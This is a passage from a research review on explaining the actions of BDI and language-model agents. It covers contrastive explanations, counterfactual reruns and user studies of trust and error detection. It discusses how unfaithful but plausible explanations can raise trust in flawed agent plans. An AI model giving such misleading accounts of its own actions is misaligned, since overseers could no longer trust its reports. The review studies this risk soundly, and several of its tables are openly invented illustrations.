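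Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions get harder. Their audit can't quite establish this, because it compares the agent's claims with the facts of the game. If an agent raises because it wrongly believes its hand is strong, and gives that as its reason, its explanation is faithful. But the judges' instructions require a low score when the stated strength of a hand doesn't match its actual strength, and a major contradiction should lower the overall score too. Harder decisions probably produce more misjudged hands, so these mistakes may account for some of the measured drop in faithfulness.

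The opposite error is also possible. An agent could describe its cards and the bet correctly and pass the audit, but have folded for some other reason.

### Editing the opponent profiles

To test whether the profiles affected play, Wang and colleagues changed one rating and reran the decision. They multiplied or divided the odds behind the rating by about 12, which turns a rating of 0.5 into 0.92 or 0.08. On average, 26% of actions changed when they edited aggressiveness, and 27% when they edited risk tolerance.

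These numbers mean little without knowing how often the agent changes its mind anyway. For aggressiveness, Wang and colleagues also reran the decisions with the original profile, 50 times for each model and direction of change. Averaged across the models, the results were as follows:

| Comparison | Actions that differed |
|---|---|
| Original decision and rerun with the same profile | 24.6% |
| Original decision and rerun with the edited profile | 25.3% |
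| Rerun with the same profile and rerun with the edited profile | 23.2% |

So nearly all of the apparent effect is ordinary variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are similar, but argue that the edits still mattered because 88% to 89% of the results were consistent with the expected direction. But if unchanged actions count as consistent, random changes would produce a score of about 87%, because 74% of actions stayed the same and half of the remaining 26% would change in the expected direction by chance.

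Overall play doesn't show a clear direction either. If agents used the aggressiveness rating, raising it and lowering it should usually have opposite effects, but in five of the six models, both edits changed the folding rate in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, folded about 5 percentage points less often after either edit.

Yet the profiles were reasonably good. The models' ratings of aggressiveness broadly matched how often the five fixed-style programs raised or folded. The reruns give almost no support for the idea that these beliefs guided the models' actions, but someone reading the log could easily conclude that they did, because it shows a sensible belief about each opponent, often followed by an action that fits it.

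These results don't prove that the agents ignored their profiles, though. Wang and colleagues changed only the numbers in each profile, not the written summary of the opponent's style. An agent might have relied on that summary, or on the opponent's recent bets, which were also in the prompt. And many poker decisions, such as folding a terrible hand, would be the same against any opponent. A better test would change the summary along with the numbers, and use decisions where a good player would respond to the difference.

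*Breaking the Chain* found the same kind of gap outside poker. Models usually gave answers that agreed with the structured records they had written, but often kept the same answer after someone edited the record. Introducing an error changed answers more easily than correcting one. The models were open and of moderate size, and larger models may behave differently.

A developer who reruns the coffee agent with Ann in her office should edit both the agent's written record and the tool result, because if the two disagreed, the agent would be right to distrust the record.

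### The price of explicit structure

Hand-written plans make explanation easiest, but Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren, in *Generalised BDI Planning*, describe writing them as a heavy burden on the designer, who also trades flexibility for speed. The coffee agent has plans for only three sources of coffee, so it has nothing to try if the user asks for tea, or if the kitchen machine breaks and the shop is closed. A language-model agent could ask around the building, and people use such agents largely because they can cope with situations like these.

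Generated plans recover some of that flexibility, but the evidence for them comes from one small grid and 53 questions. Written records fit most easily into existing language-model agents, but the model must generate extra text whenever its beliefs change. *LAMB* (2026) reduces this extra text by storing beliefs as internal numbers instead of sentences, which also removes the readable record that an explainer would want.

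None of these studies measured whether its design gave people better explanations of past actions than an ordinary language-model agent could. For now, it makes sense to use explicit structure for the choices people are most likely to question. The coffee agent could use a model to phrase a message to Ann, while ordinary code checks a stored spending limit before any purchase. If the code blocks a trip to the shop because of the limit, nobody has to test whether the limit was the real reason.

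## Choosing which reasons to tell the user

All six of the coffee agent's factors are true, but few people who ask why it took its own card want to hear them all. BDI researchers first shortened the list by always taking reasons from the same places in the goal-plan tree. More recently, they have kept only the reasons that explain why the agent chose the action over an alternative the user has in mind. Both methods start from a list of sound reasons, which a language-model agent doesn't supply.

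### Fixed patterns

Harbers and colleagues choose reasons by their position relative to the action. If someone asks why the coffee agent took its own card, the main patterns give these answers:

| Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|
| Parent goal | To get a staff card |
| Goal above the parent | To get kitchen coffee |
| Enabling belief | I have my own card |
| Next goal | To go to the kitchen |

Three user studies tested which explanation patterns people consider useful. In one, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played through a simulated fire aboard a ship. They explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words, then picked the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each. In another, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting picked explanations for 16 of a firefighter's actions at a house fire.

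The table below shows what share of their choices went to each pattern. The action types describe how an action relates to its parent goal, and *if* marks a step that the agent takes only under a certain condition. A dash means the study did not offer that pattern.

| Group and action type | Parent goal | Goal above the parent | Enabling belief | Belief one level up | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
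| Instructors, *all* | 33% | 50% | 13% | 4% | – |
| Instructors, *seq* | 51% | 21% | 28% | 0% | – |
| Novices, *all* | 25% | 16% | 50% | – | 9% |
| Novices, *one* | 8% | 8% | 85% | – | 0% |
| Novices, *seq* | 43% | 14% | 34% | – | 10% |
| Novices, *if* | 2% | 2% | 97% | – | 0% |

The remaining study used a task that most people know, making pancakes. Thirty people rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions from 1 to 5, with ten people rating each pattern. The average ratings for usefulness were:

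| Action type | Parent goal | Enabling belief | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *all* | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| *one* | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| *seq* | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Harbers and colleagues describe the best score in each row as above the average of 2.5, but the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3, so even the best pattern scored only around the middle. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues conclude from the same cooking study that explaining any action seems to require at least one element besides its parent goal. When participants could choose from the cook's whole goal tree, they picked 1.7 elements on average, often a goal and a belief together.

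Harbers and colleagues therefore recommend giving the parent goal and the enabling belief by default. For a *one* action, they replace the parent goal with the goal above it. For an *all* action whose parent goal is part of a sequence, they add the next goal. Taking a card is a *one* action, so the coffee agent would answer, "I have my own card, and I wanted kitchen coffee." That answer is short and true, but the patterns don't include preferences, so it would be just as true if the agent had borrowed a colleague's card despite having its own.

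### Experts and novices

The instructors and the cooks favoured goals, while the firefighting novices favoured beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that goals are easier to guess from the situation, so newcomers learn more from being told a belief. Experts may not realise how much trainees can guess, or they may pay more attention to the bigger picture.

This reversal is not clear-cut, because the instructors saw no *one* or *if* actions, for which the novices favoured beliefs most strongly. For *seq* actions, which both groups saw, the instructors chose one of the three goal patterns 72% of the time and the novices 67%. The groups differed more on *all* actions, where the figures were 83% and 50%. Unlike the novices, the cooks also preferred goals to beliefs for *one* actions, but their task and rating method were different. Settling the matter would take a study that gave experts and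 novices the same actions and the same options.

### Preferences and the number of reasons

A later survey did include preferences. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked 74 people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. The user normally walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys a bus ticket without asking. The participants ranked five explanations, which combined beliefs, desires, valuings (preferences) and links. A link is a statement that one action prepares for another, such as buying a ticket in order to catch the bus.

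| Contents of the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and a valuing | Highest |
| Beliefs, a valuing, a desire and a link | Middle |
| A valuing only | Middle |
| Beliefs only | Lowest |
| Beliefs and a desire | Lowest |

They then estimated how much each kind of reason affected the odds that people would prefer an explanation. A valuing raised the odds by 1,002% (to about 11 times as high), a belief by 127%, and a desire by 72%, though the difference between beliefs and desires could be chance. A link lowered the odds by 69%, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked the length rather than the link.

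The figure for valuings is probably too high. Winikoff and Sidorenko also estimated the odds for whole explanations, and these imply that people preferred beliefs with a valuing to beliefs alone by a factor of about 4.7. Those two explanations differ only in the valuing, so this factor should match the figure for valuings. Valuings had the largest effect on either estimate, though.

The survey's wording may also have helped the valuing explanation. SAM's valuing was that the bus was the quickest way home compared with walking, and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the user. This answers the question much more fully than "a bicycle was not available". A bare "I preferred the bus" might have done worse.

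An earlier survey by Winikoff and colleagues suggests that it would, and also shows that the result does not depend entirely on SAM. They gave 109 people the coffee story and five explanations to rank. The two that ranked highest were a valuing combined with beliefs and a specific comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". The goal and enabling belief that Harbers recommends ranked below both. The vague valuing "This is the best possible coffee available" came last, except among people told that Jo had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best.

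Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that designers shouldn't limit explanations to a single reason. The earlier studies seem to contradict this, since the naval instructors gave only one reason in 62 of their own 88 explanations, but those studies couldn't show whether one reason was enough. People could choose only among one-reason explanations, none of which was a preference, so their choices could show only which of those reasons was best.

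Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, made that comparison with 468 people in the UK. Each participant rated explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. For example, the robot might say that it prepared a meal because it was close to a usual mealtime. Each participant saw seven explanations of each type and rated them from 1 to 7, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49:

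| Explanation | Median total |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief | 38 |
| Goal | 36 |
| The action restated | 20 |

Nearly two-thirds of the participants rated the combined explanations at least as highly as any other type, so giving two reasons does seem better than giving one. Kopecka and colleagues did not test valuings, and nobody in these surveys watched a real robot. The evidence for including preferences still comes from two imagined scenarios in which an agent chose between a few familiar options.

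### Contrastive explanations

A question often has a foil, the alternative that the user expected. "Why did you take your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?" leaves no doubt about what the user finds puzzling. Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on the full list of factors. His function works as follows:

1. It finds the lowest goal above both the action and the foil. For the two cards, this is "get a staff card".
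2. It removes every desire that is above both of them in the tree.
3. It keeps the preconditions of the action itself but removes those of earlier actions. If the user asks about this action, the earlier ones were presumably no surprise.
4. It removes the conditions on any branch that leads to both the action and the foil.
5. It keeps the failed conditions and preferences from the choice at the lowest shared goal, and from any choice between that goal and the action. It removes those from choices higher up.

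This reduces the six factors to two:

| Factor | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | Removed | Either card would serve this goal |
| Belief: the agent has its own card | Kept | Borrowing a card does not require it |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Removed | It applies to both cards |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Removed | It concerns the choice between sources of coffee |
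| Valuing: own card over a colleague's card | Kept | It decides between the action and the foil |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Removed | It concerns the choice between sources of coffee |

How many factors the rules remove depends on the foil. Suppose the user asks, "Why did you take your own card instead of walking to the shop?" The lowest goal shared by the action and the foil is now "get coffee", at the top of the tree, and the same rules keep all six factors. Two of them are irrelevant, because neither Ann's absence nor the preference between cards explains why the agent rejected the shop. The function keeps them because it removes choices that come before the action and foil split, but not other options at the split or later choices on the way to the action. A designer could add a rule that keeps only the failed condition or preference that concerns the foil's branch.

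Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations typically are than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, and each goal had two to five children. He based these settings on the pancake cook's goal tree. He compared the lengths of the two explanations for every action in a tree and every possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

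The test measured only length. A short explanation can still leave out the reason that the user wanted.

Davies and Esfandiari get a similar result without a tree. They compare the plan that produced the action with the most similar plan that contains the foil, and list the conditions that only the foil's plan requires. In one example, a robot cleans the kitchen when its owner expected it to clean the dining room. The dining-room plan requires that the dining room is next and isn't crowded. The log records when each condition stopped being true, so the owner learns that the robot had received a report of heavy foot traffic.

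### Unstated foils

Many people just ask "why did you do that?" without naming a foil. Winikoff's function then keeps a factor if it belongs to the explanation for any valid foil. A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take but that could have started a different branch at some choice above the action being explained. The action being explained must also be able to start its own branch.

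For taking the card, the valid foils are borrowing a card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. The explanation with the shop as the foil already contains all six factors, so a user who doesn't state a foil gets the full list. The office counts as a foil even though Ann was out, because the rule depends only on the structure of the tree.

Using the kitchen machine has no valid foil because it comes at the end of a sequence the agent had already chosen. The definition, taken literally, therefore returns nothing, so the software would need a fallback, such as giving the full explanation.

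Guessing a single foil would give shorter answers, but the guess may be wrong. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the software takes tossing the pancake as the foil. Its answer mentions the spatula but omits that the first side was ready, which a user wondering about the timing would want to know. Asking the user "What did you expect instead?" is usually safer.

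### When to explain

An agent that explains every action is tiresome even if each explanation is short. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a robot that helps in a kitchen. In one scenario, the user asks it to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first, because the dishwasher door is shut and the robot can't open it while holding cups.

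For each scenario, the participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.6. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, and the paper mentions no adjustment for that, so the true uncertainty may be greater. Participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation:

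| What the explanation contained | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The facts that mattered to the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action | 1.53 |

The low score for the goal doesn't necessarily conflict with the cooking study. The user had just given the robot its goal, so they learned nothing new from "I want to load the dishwasher." Someone who has typed a request to a language-model agent will often know its goal already, too.

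Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms for Jason. One stores, for each action, the actions the user expects to follow it. If the robot's next action isn't on that list, the software triggers an explanation and adds the action to the list. The other builds the explanation from the conditions behind the current plan and the goals above it, and from the steps up to the one that will change one of those conditions. For the dishwasher, it would report that the door is shut and that the robot will open it.

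The trigger would work on a language-model agent's tool calls without access to its beliefs, but it depends only on pairs of actions. Once the coffee agent has explained taking its card after checking Ann's office, it would never explain that step again, even on a day when the check found Ann at her desk. The list should therefore include both the tool the agent called and what the tool returned. Wang and colleagues built a prototype but have not tested the algorithms with users.

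### Finding foils for a language-model agent

A language-model agent has no goal-plan tree that lists its alternatives, but an investigator can easily find out what else it might have done. They can restore the log to the point just before the agent chose a card, remove any sentence that announces the choice, and run the agent 100 times from there. If it borrows a card in 12 runs and goes to the shop in 4, those are plausible foils. The counts also indicate how likely the agent was to choose each alternative, which a goal-plan tree doesn't show.

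These foils are things the agent does in other runs, though, and the user may have had something else in mind. A user who expected the agent to message Ann and ask when she would be back can reasonably ask why it didn't, even if it never does so in 100 runs. Resampling is most useful for suggesting alternatives to a user who hasn't stated one.

A simulator allows more specific questions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model investigates the behaviour of simulated cars. The model can add or remove a car, make one act differently, or check what a car was doing at a given time. After each simulation, it drafts an explanation and either runs another query or stops, for up to ten rounds.

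In one scenario, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. When the model stopped a neighbouring car from merging, the first car stayed in its lane. The model could therefore answer that the car had moved to avoid its neighbour, and support this with a foil it had tested.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios and had another model, Claude 3.5, score the explanations. For every model, correctness scores were at least 7.7% higher than for explanations written without the simulator. The explanations from four of the five models also helped the judge predict a car's goal, but those from three made it worse at predicting the car's next action. The comparison favours AXIS because its reported results use the explanation from the round the judge scored highest, while the alternative had only one attempt.

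The cars in these tests ran on a planning algorithm, so the study doesn't show how well AXIS would explain a language-model agent. The approach should also work for agents whose tools can be simulated. The explaining model could then test what the coffee agent does if Ann is in, or if the kitchen machine is broken, though it would have to repeat each run many times.

Reruns can also do the work of the contrastive filter. The investigator changes one fact at a time and checks whether runs move between the action and the foil. With invented numbers, the results for the two cards might be:

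| Change to the prompt | Own card | Colleague's card | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 12 | 4 |
| Ann is in | 31 | 5 | 64 |
| The colleague is happy to lend the card | 47 | 49 | 4 |

Ann's presence has a large effect on whether the agent needs a card, but hardly any on which card it takes. In the runs where it took one of the two cards, it chose its own 88% of the time with Ann out and 86% with Ann in. So her absence belongs in the answer to "why didn't you go to the office?" but not in the answer about the two cards. The note about the colleague is relevant to the choice of card, since it reduces the share of those runs in which the agent chose its own to 49%. As a control, further runs should use a note that only repeats that the colleague's card is available.

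### Evidence for a preference

The surveys suggest that people particularly want to hear about preferences, but a language-model agent's log contains less evidence for preferences than for any other kind of reason. An observation in the log at least shows what information reached the model, while nothing comparable shows that the model ranked one card above the other. Developers who choose reasons by how much people like them will therefore tend to choose those with the least evidence.

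One choice can't establish a preference, even when both options were open, because the agent might have picked at random. An investigator needs repeated choices under suitable conditions to say that the agent preferred its own card.

The agent must be able to use either its own card or a colleague's, so the prompt should mention both cards and the tools should accept either. A few runs should also remove the agent's own card. If the agent then borrows the colleague's, it can find and use that option. If it gives up or goes to the shop, its usual choice may only show that it overlooks the colleague's card.

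The investigator should also vary details that shouldn't matter, especially the order of the options. The invented results below are for two agents that both took their own card in 46 of 50 runs when the prompt listed it first:

| | Own card listed first | Colleague's card listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 46 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Agent B | 46 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Agent A favours its own card in either order, although the order has some effect. In the second column, the 95% interval for its rate is about 64% to 88%, well above half. Agent B mostly takes whichever card comes first, so "it preferred its own card" would be a false explanation of its choice, and "it tends to take the first option listed" would be a better one.

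Even for Agent A, these runs don't show why it prefers its own card. Supporting a specific reason, such as "it avoids bothering colleagues", would require a test that changes how much trouble borrowing would cause. The claim also can't be broader than the runs support, so "it prefers not to borrow things" would require runs with many different errands and objects. A preference that is stable in one kind of choice may have little influence elsewhere, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they offered models the outcomes those models liked most as prizes.

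Sometimes the preference belongs to the user. SAM's explanation referred to what mattered most to the person going home, and a prompt may contain an instruction such as "keep it cheap". An explainer can cite that instruction without saying that the agent itself prefers anything. It still needs to rerun the agent without the instruction before saying that the agent avoided the shop because of it.

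### Wording reasons according to the evidence

When a BDI agent's explainer drops four of six factors, the remaining two are as well supported as before. But shortening an explanation of a language-model agent can change what it claims. "The agent wrote that it did not want to bother a colleague" is easily shortened to "the agent did not want to bother a colleague", which is a much stronger claim because it asserts the agent's motive instead of reporting what the agent wrote.

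The wording should therefore depend on what the investigator has established:

| Evidence | How to word it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A test changed the choice | Use "because", and give the size of the effect | "It used the kitchen largely because Ann was out. With Ann in, it went there in 36 of 100 reruns instead of 96." |
| A test found no clear effect | Say so | "Ann's absence made no clear difference to which card it took." |
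| The reason is in the log, but nobody has tested it | Report what the agent saw or wrote, and say that it is untested | "It wrote that the shop costs money. We have not tested whether this mattered." |
| There is no evidence | Say that the reason is unknown | "We don't know why it walked to the kitchen before checking that the machine was free." |

An explainer should use "preferred" as carefully as "because", since either word implies something about the agent's choice. Without repeated runs, the explainer can say only that both cards were available and the agent used its own card.

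An explainer should choose which of these sentences to include based on the user's question, and word them to match the evidence. It shouldn't replace an unknown reason with a well-tested one that answers a different question. If the user asks why the agent didn't borrow its colleague's card and nobody has run any tests, a good answer is, "Both cards were available, and the agent took its own. Afterwards it said that it did not want to bother a colleague, but we have not tested whether that was the reason." If someone has added the note about the colleague and rerun the agent, the answer can be, "The agent took its own card partly because it had no information that the colleague was happy to lend theirs. When we added a note saying so, it borrowed the colleague's card in 49 of 100 reruns, compared with 12 of 100 without the note."

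## Testing explanations with people

Matching the wording of an explanation to the evidence makes it accurate, but not necessarily useful. To find out whether it helps anyone, researchers have to show explanations to people and measure what changes. For someone who has read why the coffee agent used the kitchen, they could ask about at least five different outcomes:

| Outcome | Possible question |
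|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you like better? |
| Felt understanding | Do you understand why the agent went to the kitchen? |
| Trust | Would you let the agent run this errand again? |
| Prediction | Where will the agent go tomorrow if Ann is in? |
| Error detection | Did the agent do anything wrong? |

People answer the first three questions with opinions, so a false explanation can do well on all three if people find it convincing. The last two have right and wrong answers, which researchers can check against what the agent does. Researchers studying BDI agents have mostly collected opinions.

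### Contrastive explanations and trust

Winikoff tested whether people prefer contrastive explanations to full ones, and whether contrastive explanations work better. He recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read about two imaginary systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each system appeared in three scenarios, which described a situation and what the system did.

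After each scenario, participants said how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who had received an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their understanding. After the third scenario for each system, everyone answered a longer set of questions about trust. At the end, all three groups compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

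Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104, or about 35 per group. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, which asked them to agree with an obviously false statement. He excluded another 27 because their short and long answers about trust differed by at least 2 points when converted to a 10-point scale.

The second rule is risky because it excludes people based on their answers about trust, the main outcome. Someone whose trust really changed between scenarios could look inconsistent. If one type of explanation caused more of these changes, the rule would remove more people from that group, and the groups might no longer be comparable. It would help to see the results with those 27 people included.

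The median trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| System | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last column has two values because the paper appears to swap the robot and drone values between two comparisons. They are 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in the comparison of full and contrastive explanations, but 3.17 and 3.0, respectively, in the comparison with no explanation. The order of the three groups is the same either way.

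People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, although the result for the drone would not be significant after correcting for testing two systems. With either type of explanation, trust did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation.

People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one of the scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the drone's battery is low and it moves towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive explanation gives only the fact that the drone was not at the charging station, which explains why it moved there instead of charging, something few people would have wondered about.

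The other outcomes changed little. Participants who received contrastive explanations were more confident that the robot had acted correctly in two of the pancake scenarios. They reported better understanding in only one of the six scenarios, and six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time. Their ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Winikoff also cites a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but did help people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

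The most surprising result was that, in two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. Both results would narrowly lose statistical significance after a correction for testing six scenarios, but some of the full explanations were clumsy. When the robot took ingredients from a cupboard, its reasons included that it had not collected the ingredients, that it had not collected everything it needed and that it wanted to collect everything it needed.

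Two of the full explanations for the drone also seem to contain a mistake. The drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but it says it has a task to guide the first responder. The contrastive explanations leave out that statement. If some participants noticed the discrepancy and trusted the drone less because of it, they reacted sensibly, but Winikoff's analysis would count their lower trust against full explanations.

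### Explanations and following advice

Researchers can also measure whether people do what a system recommends. In *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019) studied this with children aged 6 to 14 who had type 1 diabetes. The children could use an app with a virtual robot at home for two and a half to three months. In the second phase, whenever a child opened the app, it listed four activities, such as a quiz or a video, and the robot recommended the first.

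With each child, the robot alternated between three versions of its recommendations. In one, it explained the recommendation with a goal, for example by saying it wanted the child to learn to recognise low blood sugar. In another, it expressed the goal as an emotion and said it would be happy if the child learned this. In the third, it gave no reason.

Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, reports that children followed 23% of recommendations given without an explanation, 7% with a goal explanation and 11% with an emotional one. This comparison includes only 15 of the 48 children who took part, and neither type of explanation differs significantly from no explanation after correction for multiple tests. When Kaptein combined the two types in an additional test, children followed 9% of explained recommendations, and the difference from 23% was clearer. Explanations had no significant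 effect on how long children played the quiz or how often they asked for another tip.

Kaptein suggests that the children may have skipped the longer text, already known what the activity would teach them, or resisted being told what to do. Skipping the text would not explain the result by itself, because a child who picked an activity at random would follow the recommendation 25% of the time. The children must also have often closed the list without choosing.

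If the children already knew the material, it was reasonable for them to ignore the recommendation. The robot may have made them more likely to ignore it, because it mentioned a goal picked at random from those the activity served. A child who already knew how to recognise low blood sugar might reject a video that would also have taught them something new. Kaptein measured whether the children followed the advice, but people should follow advice more often only if it is good for them.

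### Trusting flawed plans

Winikoff treats his two systems as trustworthy and generates their explanations from goal-plan trees. Apart from the apparent mistake about the drone's task, he can therefore count higher trust as a success. Researchers can't assume that a language-model agent is trustworthy or that its explanations are true. A plausible false explanation may raise trust as much as a true one, and higher trust is harmful if the agent is about to make a mistake.

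In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to use an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent showed a step-by-step plan before acting. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half could correct the agent's actions as it carried them out, so some could do both and others neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

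Like an explanation of a past action, a plan presents the agent's actions as sensible steps towards a goal. The results suggest that people find this presentation persuasive even when the plan is flawed. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones.

In the clearest case, a user wanted two currency exchanges. The plan put both into one step, although the agent could carry out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained. When people could not edit the plan, the agent always missed one exchange, yet 80% to 89% of them had trusted it.

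The other comparisons are less clear, because the correct and flawed plans were for different tasks. Some trust in flawed plans was also reasonable. He and colleagues classified the credit card plan as flawed, but when people couldn't edit it, the agent still completed the task correctly in 72% to 78% of cases. Conversely, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out.

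Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made the three correct plans worse on average. Taking part in planning or execution also took more effort and made people less confident at that stage. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model, but it still shows how little people noticed. Flaws in current models' plans are probably harder to spot.

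### Finding errors in reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in written reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one example, made up of a picture and a short text about a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

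Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments:

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing a step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradictory | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

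The first row is essential because it shows how often people report errors that aren't there. Removing a step raised the rate of error reports by only 24 percentage points, while the other two changes each raised it by more than 50. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the reasoning they examined from six models.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (averages of 3.12 and 3.23). Those who noticed an error averaged 1.99. The study doesn't show that missing the error caused the higher trust, because people who already trusted the system may have read less carefully.

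Tone also affected how often people reported errors. They did so 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used cautious words such as "might", and 40.5% when it used confident words such as "definitely". Their trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest when the reasoning was missing a step.

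These participants judged whether the reasoning was sound, which they could check against the picture and text. Judging whether it was faithful would be harder, because if a model follows a hint and then writes a coherent argument that doesn't mention the hint, the reader has nothing to compare the argument with. People would therefore probably notice a missing cause less often than these participants noticed missing steps. Park and colleagues also asked directly about errors, which may have made participants read more carefully than they would when using an agent.

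People's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of presenting a model's reasoning to 50 people. Their preferences, their success at finding errors and the accuracy of their trust did not match. Simpler chain-of-thought traces were better for finding and locating errors, but people's preferences did not reflect this.

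Checking explanations against a log, as the annotator for Vineis and colleagues did, doesn't settle whether the explanations help users either. An explanation can match every log entry and still leave the user unable to predict what the agent will do.

None of these studies asked people to predict an agent's next action. Some of the explanations that Gyevnár and colleagues tested made a language model worse at predicting a simulated car's next action. Such explanations might also mislead people, so a study needs to test people directly.

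### Including unfaithful explanations

A study that tests only faithful explanations can't show whether people can tell them from unfaithful ones. Suppose people accept 80% of faithful explanations and 70% of unfaithful ones. The study would report 80% acceptance, even though people can barely tell the two kinds apart.

If half of the explanations are faithful, people in this example judge them correctly only 55% of the time:

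(0.80 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.55.

The 0.30 is the share of unfaithful explanations they reject. Guessing would give 50%. Of the explanations they accept, only 53% are faithful.

A better study would also vary whether the agent acted correctly. Suppose the user asks the coffee agent for the cheapest coffee, so the free coffee in the kitchen is the right choice and the shop is wrong. Participants could see one of four combinations:

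| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the kitchen | "I went there because the coffee is free." | "I went there because Ann was out." |
| Agent goes to the shop | "I went there because it was first on the list." | "I went there because it is the best value." |

The researchers have to establish which explanations are faithful before the study starts. For a language-model agent, they can rerun the errand with the relevant facts changed. They might find that the agent stops going to the shop when the shop is no longer first on the list, and that Ann's presence has no clear effect on trips to the kitchen. They can also limit the study to cases where the reruns show a large, clear effect.

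Faithful and unfaithful explanations would be easier to prepare for a BDI agent, because its program and log show which reasons the interpreter used. Researchers could compute a faithful explanation, then make an unfaithful version by replacing one of the reasons with a belief that made no difference. They could then test whether people can tell the two apart without first working out how to explain a language model. They would still need to repeat the study with language-model agents, whose mistakes and wording may be different.

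Park and colleagues come closest to this design. They paired both sound and flawed reasoning with verdicts that matched or contradicted the benchmark's answer. But they varied soundness instead of faithfulness, and their main results average over right and wrong verdicts, which can hide the most important effect.

The next table gives invented results for the coffee study, with a third group that receives no explanation. Each number is the share of participants who approve of the agent's choice:

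| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Wrong action | 35% | 75% | 60% |
| Average | 62.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| Difference between right and wrong | 55 points | 13 points | 25 points |

The last row shows that faithful explanations help people reject the wrong action, while unfaithful ones leave people less able to tell right actions from wrong ones than no explanation would. A study that included only right actions would miss this, because it would find almost no difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations. If a study included both right and wrong actions but counted higher approval as success, unfaithful explanations would appear to be the best.

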